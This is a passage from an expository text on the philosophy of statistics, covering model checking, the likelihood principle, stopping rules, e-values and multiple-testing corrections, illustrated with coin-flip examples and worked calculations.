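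Gelman and Shalizi use Mercury to argue that scientists can reject a theory without having a better one. By the early twentieth century, Mercury's orbit, the Michelson–Morley experiment and several other anomalies had shown that classical physics needed changing, before relativity and quantum mechanics provided the changes. Today physicists agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are incompatible, so they cannot both be exactly right, but there is no agreed replacement. The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by "reject". Scientists can stop believing that a theory is exactly true without a rival, but will usually go on using it until they have something better.

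### Dividing the blame

As the Duhem–Quine problem implies, a failed check counts against a combination of assumptions. In principle, a Bayesian can calculate how much to blame each one. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) does this for a nineteenth-century puzzle about why the Moon seemed to be speeding up. Laplace thought he had explained the effect with Newton's theory, and astronomers saw this as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the same observations conflicted with the theory, but astronomers treated this as only a minor embarrassment.

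Dorling argues that this was reasonable. To derive a prediction, astronomers had to assume that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter. Dorling gives Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and this auxiliary assumption 0.6, and treats them as independent. If both are true, the observed effect cannot occur. If the assumption is false, the effect is equally probable whether Newton's theory is true or false. If the assumption is true and Newton's theory is false, the effect is one-fiftieth as probable as when the assumption is false, because Dorling judges that only about 2 per cent of the probability given to rival theories belonged to those that would predict it.

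| Newton's theory | Auxiliary assumption | Prior probability | Relative probability of the observation | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.897 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. Even if the auxiliary assumption had started at 0.99, above Newton's theory, it would have fallen to about 0.17 and Newton's theory only to 0.75. Newton's theory loses so little probability because most of its rivals could not explain the observation either. If they all could, its probability would have fallen from 0.9 to about 0.78 with the original starting probabilities. Dorling thinks that in the social sciences, rival theories usually can explain the observation. For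 instance, Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, and most rival theories could easily explain why they rose.

Dorling's calculation shows how scientists can reasonably keep a theory after a failed prediction, but its inputs are guesses about what astronomers believed. The 2 per cent includes an allowance for theories nobody had thought of. Gelman and Shalizi would say this is the number a scientist is least able to supply.

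### A white swan and the missing rivals

Mayo objects that beating one rival doesn't make a hypothesis well tested. For example, a single white swan rules out "all swans are black" but doesn't show whether 90 per cent of swans are white.

Suppose we look at ten swans and three are white. The Bayes factor in favour of "90 per cent of swans are white" over "all swans are black" is infinite, because a white swan is impossible under the second hypothesis. But the same data favour "30 per cent are white" over "90 per cent are white" by about 30,000 to 1. A predictive check would also have shown that the 90 per cent hypothesis fits badly, since if it were true, three or fewer white swans in ten would turn up only about nine times in a million.

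Mayo calls this mistake the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. Avoiding it requires two hypotheses that together cover every possibility in the model, such as "at least 90 per cent" and "less than 90 per cent". She accepts that her objection to Bayes factor tests doesn't apply to all Bayesian inference, since a Bayesian can put a prior on every percentage. Even then, the hypotheses cover every possibility only within the model. If the ten swans all belonged to one family, their colours would not be independent, and the model's assumption of independence would be false whatever the percentage.

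People who reject a hypothesis only in favor of a better one also have to say which rivals count. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". For 100 coin flips, this rival gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, while the hypothesis of a fair coin gives it $1/2^{100}$. A Bayesian can reply that before the flips there were $2^{100}$ such rivals, one for each sequence. If they share their prior probability equally, each gets $1/2^{100}$ of it, which exactly cancels the advantage. This reply relies on model priors, so someone who looks only at the Bayes factor for the rival that matches the observed sequence cannot use it.

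### Does the statistic bring in a rival?

One reply to Gelman and Shalizi is that nobody really tests a model without an alternative. Mayo says that choosing a statistic, or deciding which errors to plot, already implies a type of departure from the model. We counted switches between heads and tails because we suspected that each flip affected the next. Gelman and King could see the problem with their first model because they plotted separate lines for states that had and had not redrawn their districts. Gelman and Shalizi also recommend choosing statistics sensitive to particular errors.

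This is correct, but a suspicion is much less specific than an explicit hypothesis. "Each flip affects the next" gives no definite probability to 65 changes in 99 opportunities. To calculate a Bayes factor, we have to say how strong the effect might be. If the alternative treats every chance of a change from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the data favour it over a fair coin by about 16.5 to 1. If it sets the chance at 0.95, the data overwhelmingly favour the fair coin. The predictive check needed neither assumption. A researcher with only a rough idea of what might be wrong with a model can therefore test it before having a rival that makes predictions.

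A failed check doesn't show which rival model is right. If a coin changes face too often, the flipper might be turning it over between flips, or somebody might have made up the results, thinking that random sequences alternate more than they do. Mayo warns against immediately adopting a model of one kind of dependence when the test could not have distinguished it from other kinds.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, concludes that a check should end with fitting a larger model. For the coin, we could add an unknown chance of changing face from one toss to the next. If we start by treating all values of that chance as equally likely, the posterior distribution puts about 95 per cent of the probability between 0.56 and 0.74. Unlike the tail probability, this range estimates the size of the effect. Gelman and Shalizi also like to expand their models,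 so the two approaches differ little in practice. But Kruschke thinks the tail probability is unnecessary, while Gelman and Shalizi want to be able to discover a misfit before they know what to add.

Passing a check also causes a problem, as the statistician Stephen Senn pointed out. If a simple model passes, a researcher may go on as if it had been known to be true from the start, even though the data may also be compatible with a richer model. The final estimates will then look more certain than they should. Senn thought Gelman and Shalizi's applied work was excellent but was not convinced by their explanation of why it succeeds. Gelman and Shalizi conceded that choosing a model by its fit changes the statistical properties of the whole procedure, and that they did not know how much this mattered.

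### The humble Bayesian

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that Bayesians should check their models but see no reason to give up Bayes factors. They criticise an "overconfident" Bayesian who computes odds of a million to one between two models and concludes that the favoured one is almost certainly true. A humble Bayesian uses odds only to compare the available models, without assuming that their probabilities add up to one. This leaves room for other models, and a failed check is a reason to add one.

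In the example of 90 heads in 100 flips, a check would show a humble Bayesian that chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.6 both fit the data very badly. That would prompt them to add a chance of 0.9, which fits better than 0.6 by a Bayes factor of about 7 billion.

Morey and colleagues also question whether Gelman and Shalizi are falsifying anything. A statistical model makes some data very improbable but doesn't rule them out, and Gelman and Shalizi have no theory of how improbable the data must be to falsify the model. Model checks may also be little help in choosing between two very different theories, since both will probably fail in different ways. Psychologists often face this choice, and Morey and colleagues think a Bayes factor is better suited to it.

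Their other objection concerns the prior. Gelman and Shalizi say it need not represent anyone's beliefs, and compare it to a device for smoothing estimates. But the simulated data in a posterior predictive check come from the posterior, which depends on the prior. If the prior is not really a probability distribution, it is hard to say what the tail probability means.

Gelman and Shalizi took this last objection seriously. They had argued that strong assumptions are useful because they give a model more ways to fail, and they accepted that by refusing to commit to the prior, they lose some chances to refute it. They still thought that Bayes factors depend too much on arbitrary parts of a model to be useful. They also admitted that they had no settled way to decide when a discrepancy is large enough to matter or what to do about it, and were still struggling with this in their applied work.

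## The case for reporting likelihoods, and whether the stopping rule matters

Much of the distrust of Bayes factors comes from the parameter prior, which one researcher has to choose for every reader. Likelihoodists would leave that choice to the readers. They think a scientific paper should report how well each hypothesis predicted the data, not how probable the hypotheses are. A. W. F. Edwards, a geneticist and statistician, defended this position in *Likelihood* (1972), as did Richard Royall in *Statistical Evidence* (1997). In *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald write that likelihoodists found Bayesian statistics too subjective, and thought frequentists cared too much about decisions and not enough about evidence.

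Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and committed Bayesian, makes the same recommendation in a dialogue between a scientist, a Bayesian and a confused undergraduate. The scientist assumes that Bayesians want papers to report posterior probabilities, and the Bayesian is horrified. A posterior probability depends on all the relevant evidence, and the people who ran one experiment may not know about all of it. Even if they did, another paper could change the posterior a week later, while the likelihoods they calculated from their own data would stay the same.

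Likelihoods are also easy to combine. If one experiment favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B by 4 to 1, and an independent experiment favours A by 9 to 1, together they favour A by 36 to 1. Multiplying p-values of 0.05 and 0.01 does not give a valid combined p-value of 0.0005. But likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if A and B each give definite probabilities for the results of both experiments.

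### Five heads and a tail

Yudkowsky's main example is a coin that lands heads five times and then tails (HHHHHT). Calculating a p-value for the hypothesis that the coin is fair requires knowing why the flipping stopped. If the experimenter planned six flips, 14 of the 64 possible sequences have at least five heads or at least five tails. If the experimenter planned to stop at the first tail, the possible results are T, HT, HHT and so on, and a fair coin needs six or more flips only if the first five are all heads.

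| Plan | Results at least as extreme | p-value | Likelihood ratio, 5/6 against 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six flips, one-sided test | At least five heads | 7/64, or 0.11 | 4.3 |
| Six flips, two-sided test | At least five of either face | 14/64, or 0.22 | 4.3 |
| Stop at the first tail | First tail on the sixth flip or later | 1/32, or 0.03 | 4.3 |

Only the last p-value is below 0.05, so the same six flips can be significant or not depending on what the experimenter intended. The likelihood of each possible chance of heads, $\theta$, is

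$$L(\theta) = \theta^5(1-\theta)$$

under both plans. It is about 0.067 if $\theta$ is 5/6 and 0.016 if $\theta$ is 1/2, which gives the ratio of 4.3.

*Eliezer’s example on Bayesian statistics is wr… oops!* begins as an attempt to prove Yudkowsky wrong about this and ends up agreeing with him. The two plans give very different probabilities to most results. For example, HTHTTH can happen if the plan is to flip six times but not if the plan is to stop at the first tail. But both plans give the observed result, HHHHHT, the same probability for any value of $\theta$. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains more generally that a stopping rule may make some data especially probable, but it does so under both hypotheses, so its effect cancels out of the ratio. This assumes that the decision to stop depends only on the flips so far. If a friend who had examined the coin told the experimenter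 when to stop, the timing could itself be evidence.

A paper that reported the whole curve $L(\theta)$ would let readers calculate Bayes factors with their own parameter priors. Someone who thinks a biased coin is equally likely to have any chance of heads from 0 to 1 would get a Bayes factor of about 1.5 in favour of bias. Someone who is sure a biased coin would favour heads, and considers every chance from 0.5 to 1 equally likely, would get about 2.9.

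The curve still depends on a model that assumes the flips are independent and the chance of heads is constant. Yudkowsky therefore wants researchers to publish their raw data too, so that others can calculate likelihoods for hypotheses the researchers hadn't considered. Models with several unknown quantities are harder to handle. A reader who cares only about the average height in a population still has to account for the unknown spread of heights, and likelihoodists have proposed several ways to do this.

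### The likelihood principle

Reporting only likelihoods makes sense if the likelihood principle is true. It says that, within a model, all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihoods. If two sets of data have likelihoods $L_1$ and $L_2$, and

$$L_1(\theta) = c\,L_2(\theta)$$

for every $\theta$, with the same constant $c$ throughout, they are equivalent as evidence about $\theta$. Someone who planned six flips and recorded only "one tail" has a likelihood of $6\theta^5(1-\theta)$, because the tail could have come at any of six places. The 6 makes no difference to any ratio, so this person has the same evidence about $\theta$ as someone who recorded the whole sequence.

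P-values violate the principle because they include the probabilities of results that did not happen. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with a story by the statistician John Pratt. A statistician calculates a p-value from an engineer's voltage measurements, then notices that the voltmeter only goes up to 10. None of the readings was that high, but the meter would have cut off any that were, so the statistician has to redo the analysis. The engineer says a second meter would have measured any higher voltages, and the statistician is relieved. The next day the engineer discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician says a new analysis is needed after all. The engineer is astounded, because the experiment would have taught them the same thing whether or not the second meter worked.

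In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that anyone who accepts two modest-sounding principles must also accept the likelihood principle. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of an experiment are equivalent evidence if they agree on a summary that keeps everything relevant to the parameter. For six planned flips of a coin, the number of heads is such a summary. Under the conditionality principle, only the experiment performed matters, so in Cox's example of the precise and rough instruments, researchers should consider only the instrument they used. Many frequentists find both principles plausible, but the likelihood principle conflicts with their methods. Mayo and others have disputed Birnbaum's proof, and Greg Gandenberger has published a new one. Birnbaum later gave up the likelihood principle because he wanted a concept of evidence that limited the probability of being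 seriously misled.

### Sampling until the result looks good

Frequentists have a good reason to care about when an experiment stops. Yudkowsky's scientist wants a procedure that rarely reports an effect when there is none. If somebody plans six flips and gets six heads, the two-sided p-value is 0.03, meaning a fair coin would produce a result that extreme only 3 per cent of the time. But somebody who checks the p-value after every flip, and stops once it falls below 0.05, has many chances to get a significant result from a fair coin. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* says that for a frequentist, ignoring the stopping rule "is really no better than making up data".

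Patra and Jha simulated studies that compared two groups with no real difference between them. When researchers looked at the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, 37.6 per cent of the studies produced a false positive.

With no limit on the number of flips, someone who tests in this way is certain to reject a fair coin eventually. After $n$ flips, the test depends on how far the number of heads is from $n/2$, measured in standard deviations:

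$$z = \frac{\text{heads} - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

In a large sample the test rejects when $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. As the flips accumulate, the share of heads approaches one half, but $z$ keeps fluctuating. If the tester makes the sample 100 times larger, the old flips contribute only a tenth of their previous $z$ to the new one. The new $z$ is therefore almost a fresh draw, with about a 5 per cent chance of being beyond the threshold. A tester who keeps enlarging the sample will eventually get a rejection, though it may take an enormous number of flips. Raising the threshold to any higher fixed value delays the rejection but does not prevent it.

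The statistician Peter Armitage pressed this point against people who thought stopping rules were irrelevant. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage discussed it in a 1963 paper recommending Bayesian statistics to psychologists. (This Edwards was a psychologist, not the Edwards who wrote *Likelihood*.) If experimenters can be certain of a significant result by collecting data until they get one, a likelihoodist who ignores the stopping rule needs some assurance that they can't be equally certain of a large likelihood ratio.

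### How often a likelihood ratio can mislead

For a simple null hypothesis, and an alternative that the experimenter fixed in advance, there is such an assurance. Let $P_0$ be the probability if the null hypothesis is true, and let $L_n$ be the likelihood ratio in favour of the alternative after $n$ flips. Then for any $k$ above 1,

$$P_0(L_n \ge k \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

The proof starts from all the sequences of flips that end just as the ratio first reaches $k$ or more. Each is at least $k$ times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. An experiment can produce at most one of them, so their probabilities under the alternative add up to no more than 1. Their probabilities under the null hypothesis therefore add up to no more than $1/k$.

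An experimenter who wants a ratio of 100 to 1 against a true null hypothesis will thus fail at least 99 times in 100, no matter how long the experiment lasts. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the scientist proposes to check this with a program that flips a fair coin up to 300 times and looks for a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a 55 per cent chance of heads. The Bayesian replies that a friend has already written essentially the same program, which found such a ratio at some point in only 1.4 per cent of runs.

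The bound for a ratio of 20 is 5 per cent. The simulation gave a lower rate because it stopped at 300 flips. Each head multiplies the ratio by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9, so reaching 20 to 1 at the 300th flip takes 173 heads. With no limit on flips, the rate would be between 4.5 and 5 per cent.

Yudkowsky concludes that likelihoods have no equivalent of "p-hacking", adjusting an analysis until the p-value is low enough. He relies on a theorem that a Bayesian cannot expect an experiment to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. A commenter on the blog post objected that researchers often need to pass a threshold, and can still improve their chances of doing so. The commenter compared this to a casino where every bet is fair. Nobody can make money there on average, but a gambler who needs ten times the original stake can get it 10 per cent of the time, by losing everything the other 90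 per cent. Experimenters can therefore exploit a threshold for likelihood ratios, but the bound limits how much.

The bound doesn't protect readers if people leave out data. The same commenter imagined someone flipping ten coins and showing the audience only the heads. Yudkowsky mentions omitting data as a way to deceive with likelihoods, although elsewhere in the dialogue he says only outright lying would work. Another commenter defended him by saying that scientists who publish a paper implicitly claim to have disclosed everything relevant, so leaving something out is lying. But published research can mislead even if every paper is honest and complete, because researchers may never submit their less exciting results.

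### Fitted alternatives and default priors

The bound also requires an alternative that does not depend on the data. For example, someone might flip a fair coin twice and then compare "the coin is fair" with whichever chance of heads fits the result best. After two heads, the best-fitting chance is 1, and the ratio in its favour is 4. After two tails, the best-fitting chance is 0, and the ratio is again 4. After one of each, the best-fitting chance is one half, and the ratio is 1. A fair coin therefore gives a ratio of 4 half the time, which exceeds the bound of a quarter.

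The average ratio, 2.5, is also too high. When a simple null hypothesis is true, the likelihood ratio for a fixed alternative averages exactly 1 after any planned number of flips. With unlimited flips, the ratio for the best-fitting value will eventually pass any threshold, just as $z$ does.

In the HHHHHT example, the observed share of heads was 5/6, so setting $\theta$ to 5/6 gives the highest possible ratio, 4.3. Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose that they were already considering 5/6 for some reason. If they chose it because of the flips, the ratio is still 4.3, but the bound no longer limits how often a fair coin would produce a ratio that large.

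Someone who doesn't know which alternative to choose can average over many of them, as a Bayes factor does. With a simple null hypothesis, the bound still holds as long as the parameter prior is fixed in advance, because the average is then a definite set of probabilities for the data. de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, credit Edwards, Lindman and Savage with noticing this. They add that the bound may not hold with some of the default priors in statistical software.

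When a null hypothesis is composite, the proof of the bound doesn't apply separately to each possibility it includes. Suppose the null hypothesis is that men and women vote Democrat at the same unknown rate, and the alternative is that each sex has its own rate. Under both hypotheses, all rates are equally likely beforehand. We ask one man and one woman how they vote. The Bayes factor in favour of different rates is 3/4 if their votes match and 3/2 if they don't. If the rate is one half for both sexes, the votes are as likely to match as not, so the Bayes factor averages 1.125. Its average is 1 when taken over all the rates that the null hypothesis allows.

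De Heide and Grünwald found that a default Bayes factor for tables of this kind lacks the guarantee. The standard Bayesian t-test, which compares averages, has it, even though its null hypothesis doesn't specify the spread of the measurements. Its prior for the spread makes the Bayes factor behave the same way whatever the true spread is.

Some default priors also depend on the plan for collecting data. For a fixed number of coin flips, a rule invented by Jeffreys gives the prior

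$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}},$$

where the $\pi$ on the right is the ordinary number. If the plan is to stop after three heads in a row, the same rule gives a different prior, whose total is infinite. People who choose their priors in this way violate the likelihood principle, because their Bayes factors depend on the stopping rule.

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians, by which he meant that the posterior odds remain accurate, not that false alarms stay limited. He simulated 20,000 data sets from each of two hypotheses, stopping each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. He then checked the odds against how many of the data sets each hypothesis had produced. Among data sets with odds of 3.5 to 1 for the null hypothesis, for example, the null hypothesis should have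 produced about 3.5 times as many as the alternative. The ratios in the simulation matched the odds.

Rouder drew a new effect size from the prior for each data set that had an effect. When de Heide and Grünwald repeated the exercise for a t-test with a fixed effect, such as a fertiliser that raises the average height of wheat from 1 metre to 1.3, the odds were slightly wrong with a planned sample size and much worse with optional stopping. Rouder's result is therefore reassuring for people who believe their priors, but users of default priors often don't. If corn normally grows to 2 metres, a common default prior can imply a more than one in twenty chance that a new fertiliser will add at least 6 metres. And when de Heide and Grünwald offered several users of Jeffreys's coin prior a small bet that was favourable according to that prior, most of them refused.

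### E-values

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that cannot be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a gambler has after starting with one dollar and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. A large e-value is therefore evidence that the null hypothesis is false. Statisticians have studied e-values in their own right only since about 2020, although they had used particular examples for much longer.

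To test the hypothesis that a coin is fair, the gambler divides the money between heads and tails before each flip. Each dollar on the correct face becomes two, and the rest are lost. Suppose the gambler puts a share $(h+1)/(m+2)$ on heads, where $m$ is the number of flips so far and $h$ the number of heads among them. For HHHHHT, the bets are as follows.

| Flip | Share on heads | Result | Money multiplied by | Dollars afterwards |
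|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | Heads | 4/3 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3/4 | Heads | 3/2 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4/5 | Heads | 8/5 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 5/6 | Heads | 5/3 | 5.33 |
| 6 | 6/7 | Tails | 2/7 | 1.52 |

The final 1.52 is also the Bayes factor against a fair coin if every other chance of heads is equally likely beforehand. The gambler learns from the flips, but bases each bet only on earlier ones. A gambler who put 5/6 on heads every time would have ended with 4.3 dollars, which is the likelihood ratio for that chance of heads against a fair coin. That 4.3 is an e-value only if the gambler chose 5/6 before the first flip.

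The $1/k$ bound applies to this kind of betting. If the coin is fair, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever having 20 dollars, so a researcher can check the total after every flip and reject the null hypothesis if it reaches 20. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, a procedure based on e-values gave false alarms in 2.2 per cent of studies, while unadjusted p-values gave them in 37.6 per cent.

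Betting has less power than a significance test when the sample size is fixed. Suppose a gambler puts 60 per cent of his money on heads and the rest on tails at every flip, and looks only once, after 100 flips. He needs 63 heads to turn one dollar into 20, but a one-sided significance test at the 0.05 level needs only 59. If the chance of heads is really 0.6, the test detects the bias about 62 per cent of the time and the gambler about 31 per cent. However, the gambler may look earlier, or keep flipping after the hundredth flip, without raising the false-positive rate above 0.05.

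E-values can be evidence against a hypothesis even if nobody has proposed a serious rival. Chugg and colleagues give the example of compressing a file of supposedly random bits with the program zip. If the bits were independent fair coin flips, a large saving would be very improbable, and saving 10 bits corresponds to an e-value of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. We can rewrite this as a likelihood ratio, with an alternative under which longer compressed files are less probable. Nobody thinks that zip describes how the bits arose, but the alternative is still useful for detecting that something is wrong.

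For the same reason, a small e-value is not necessarily evidence for the null hypothesis. A gambler who splits the money equally between heads and tails always has one dollar, however biased the coin is.

### How e-values compare with the other measures

Chugg and colleagues compared e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria that statisticians and philosophers have proposed for a measure of evidence. Five of these criteria are most relevant to stating a rival hypothesis and to stopping rules.

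| Criterion | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor, prior fixed in advance | e-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no stated rival | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits false alarms | Yes | Yes | Not in general | Yes |
| Allows stopping at any time | No | Yes | Yes | Some do |
| Obeys the likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | Some do, in part |

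Researchers can stop at any time only if they build up the e-value one observation at a time, like the gambler's money. An e-value designed for a complete batch of 100 flips has no meaning after 37.

Researchers can multiply e-values from separate batches even when the first result prompted them to collect the second. In one of Chugg and colleagues' examples, a trial with 50 patients gives a p-value of 0.1, and a manager who finds this promising pays for another 30 patients. The usual methods of combining p-values fail here because they assume that the researchers would have collected the second batch regardless of the first result. In a variation, the manager agrees to the extra patients after hearing only that the result was promising, then learns the p-value and cancels them. Even then, the original p-value is no longer valid, because a different result would have led to a larger trial.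 With e-values, the researchers could multiply the two batches' values in the first case and report the first batch's value alone in the second.

Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald conclude that no single e-value satisfies every criterion, but that for each criterion some e-value satisfies it at least partly. They also find that e-values as a class satisfy more of the criteria than any other measure that can handle composite hypotheses. Ramdas and Grünwald helped to develop e-values. All three warn against judging measures by counting the criteria they satisfy. A likelihoodist would give no credit for limiting false alarms, and Mayo would give none for obeying the likelihood principle.

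The main weakness they acknowledge is that two people can get different e-values from the same data. For HHHHHT, the gambler in the table ends with 1.52 dollars, but one who always puts 60 per cent on heads ends with 1.99. Statisticians have not agreed how to choose the best bets when the alternative is composite. Chugg and colleagues reply that researchers also have to choose a test statistic for a p-value and a prior for a Bayes factor. This is fair, but likelihoodists had hoped to leave such choices to the reader, whereas a gambler has to make them before the coin is flipped.

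## Does it matter whether the hypothesis came before the data?

If the likelihood principle is true, the evidence for a hypothesis doesn't depend on whether someone proposed it before or after seeing the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100. That result is 7.5 times as probable if the chance of heads is 60 per cent as it is if the coin is fair. The ratio is the same whether someone proposed 60 per cent a week earlier or after counting the heads. Mayo quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, who wrote in 1977 that the principle implies "the irrelevance of predesignation".

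This is hard to accept, because anyone can find a hypothesis that fits after seeing the data. Under Barnard's rival hypothesis, that things had to turn out as they did, any result has a probability of 1. Nobody could have stated that hypothesis beforehand except by guessing the result.

### Searching a failed drug trial

Mayo's example is a randomised trial in which a drug shows no benefit. The researcher then searches the data by age, sex, education, employment and medical condition, and tries different measures of benefit, until the treated patients in some subgroup did better than the untreated ones. "The drug helps women over 60" may now have a much higher likelihood than "the drug does nothing". Mayo does not count this high likelihood ratio as evidence if the search was very likely to find some such subgroup even with a useless drug.

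She compares the researcher to the proverbial Texas marksman, who finds a cluster of his own bullet holes and draws a target around it. The holes would be inside the target however badly he shot, because he chose where to draw it after shooting.

The risk is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the drug does nothing, and the researcher tests 20 separate subgroups at the 0.05 level. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

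$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Searching also produces misleading Bayes factors. Suppose someone flips 20 fair coins 100 times each and reports only the coin with the most heads. A single coin picked in advance has a 2.8 per cent chance of landing heads 60 times or more, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 44 per cent. Any coin that does has a Bayes factor of at least 7.5 in favour of a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads rather than a fair one. The bound on misleading likelihood ratios doesn't cover this case because it applies to a comparison that the experimenter chose beforehand.

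### Corrections for multiple tests

Frequentists deal with the problem of multiple tests by making each test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so someone who does 20 tests rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.0025 (0.05/20). The probability of at least one false alarm is then no more than 5 per cent. This works even if the tests are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

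The Bonferroni correction reduces a test's power. In a one-sided test of a coin, correcting for 20 coins raises the number of heads needed in 100 flips from 59 to 65, and the chance of detecting a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time falls from about 62 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of rejected null hypotheses that are true. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The researcher then finds the last p-value below its threshold, and rejects its null hypothesis and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The first five thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075,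 0.01 and 0.0125, so the researcher rejects four null hypotheses. The researcher would have rejected one with the Bonferroni correction and five with no correction. Geneticists who test thousands of genes at once often prefer this method because they can tolerate a few false leads in a long list.

Both corrections require knowing the number of tests. The researcher who searched the drug trial may not know it, because different data would have led to different tests. Listing the tests beforehand provides the number.

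Frequentists also have to decide which tests to correct for together. A researcher who tests 20 drugs in one paper would normally correct for 20 tests, but few people would correct for every test in a career. The awkward result is that two researchers may have identical data on the same drug, but only one may find a significant effect, because the other also tested 19 unrelated drugs.

### A hypothesis tailored to 20 flips

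Bayesians can penalise a tailored hypothesis without counting tests, by the same reasoning they use to answer Barnard. Yudkowsky imagines someone who flips a coin 20 times and then suggests that somebody rigged it to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis has a likelihood advantage of about a million to one over a fair coin, but about a million such hypotheses were equally plausible before the flips.

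Let $r$ be the prior probability that the coin is rigged to produce some particular sequence, divided equally among all the sequences, and suppose that otherwise it is fair. The posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{rigged for this sequence} \mid D)}{P(\text{fair} \mid D)} = 2^{20} \times \frac{r/2^{20}}{1-r} = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The million cancels, so the odds that the coin is rigged are the same as before the flips. If $r$ was one in 10,000 before the flips, it is still one in 10,000 after them.

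Yudkowsky makes an exception for somebody who wrote down this one sequence in advance, handed it over in an envelope, and gave out no other envelopes. The prior probability of rigging no longer has to be divided among a million sequences, because only one was written down. If the coin is fair, the chance that the envelope matches is about one in a million. If the person who wrote the prediction rigged the coin, a match is certain. After a match, someone who had put the chance of rigging at one in 10,000 should put the odds at about 105 to 1 in favor of it. If the person had given out a different envelope for every possible sequence, one of them would have been certain to match, so the match would not be evidence of rigging.

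When a hypothesis was stated can therefore matter to a Bayesian, even though Bayes' rule has no term for timing. The envelope is an extra piece of data, and its contents would be a remarkable coincidence if the coin were fair.

The prior penalty also works for the search through 20 coins. Suppose a Bayesian thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all of them are fair, and a 50 per cent chance that exactly one, equally likely to be any of the 20, lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each coin then has a 1 in 40 chance of being the biased one. If one coin gives 60 heads and the other 19 give 50 each, the odds that this coin is biased, as against all of them being fair, are 7.5/20, or about 0.37, so the result is not convincing. Here the Bayesian divides the prior by 20, much as the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 20.

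### Is the fault in the claim or in the test?

Mayo thinks this reply misses the point. A claim found by searching may be believable. Many drugs work better in some age groups, so a Bayesian may have no reason to give "the drug helps women over 60" a low prior. In her view, the search damages "the capability of the test to have unearthed errors", and a low prior is the wrong way to express this. She adds that lowering a prior because of how the experiment was done breaks the Bayesians' own rules. The Bayesian Dennis Lindley asked why one's knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

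However, a Bayesian whose prior is right doesn't have to lower it because of the search. In the box of 1,000 coins described earlier, 990 are fair and 10 land heads 60 per cent of the time. Suppose one person draws a coin at random, flips it 100 times and gets 60 heads, while another flips all 1,000 coins 100 times each and picks out one that gave 60 heads. Each of the two coins has about a 7 per cent chance of being biased. The search makes no difference, however many coins it covers, because each coin's prior odds of being biased were 1 to 99 all along.

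The conclusion then depends on the prior, and here Mayo's worry is justified. The composition of the box is known, but a researcher with a dredged subgroup has to choose a prior, usually after seeing the result. Once a drug appears to help women over 60, it is easy to think of a biological reason why it should. An even chance may then seem reasonable, and a Bayes factor of 7.5 raises it to 88 per cent. Readers cannot check what prior the researcher would have chosen before seeing the result. A published Bayes factor doesn't show the penalty either, because it leaves out the model prior.

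Penalizing hypotheses tailored to the data is sound, but it gives little protection when the person who should apply the penalty wants the hypothesis to be true.

Mayo accepts that some searches are harmless, and gives DNA matching as an example. Suppose police compare DNA from a crime scene with a million profiles, and the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each profile. The chance of any false match in the whole search is about one in a thousand, so a match is still good evidence. The number of comparisons matters because it affects the chance of error, which stays small here.

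### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long argued about the same question for scientific theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early writers called a consequence of a theory a "prediction" if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an "accommodation" if somebody had. People tend to think that a scientist who passes off an accommodation as a prediction is cheating, which makes sense only if predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

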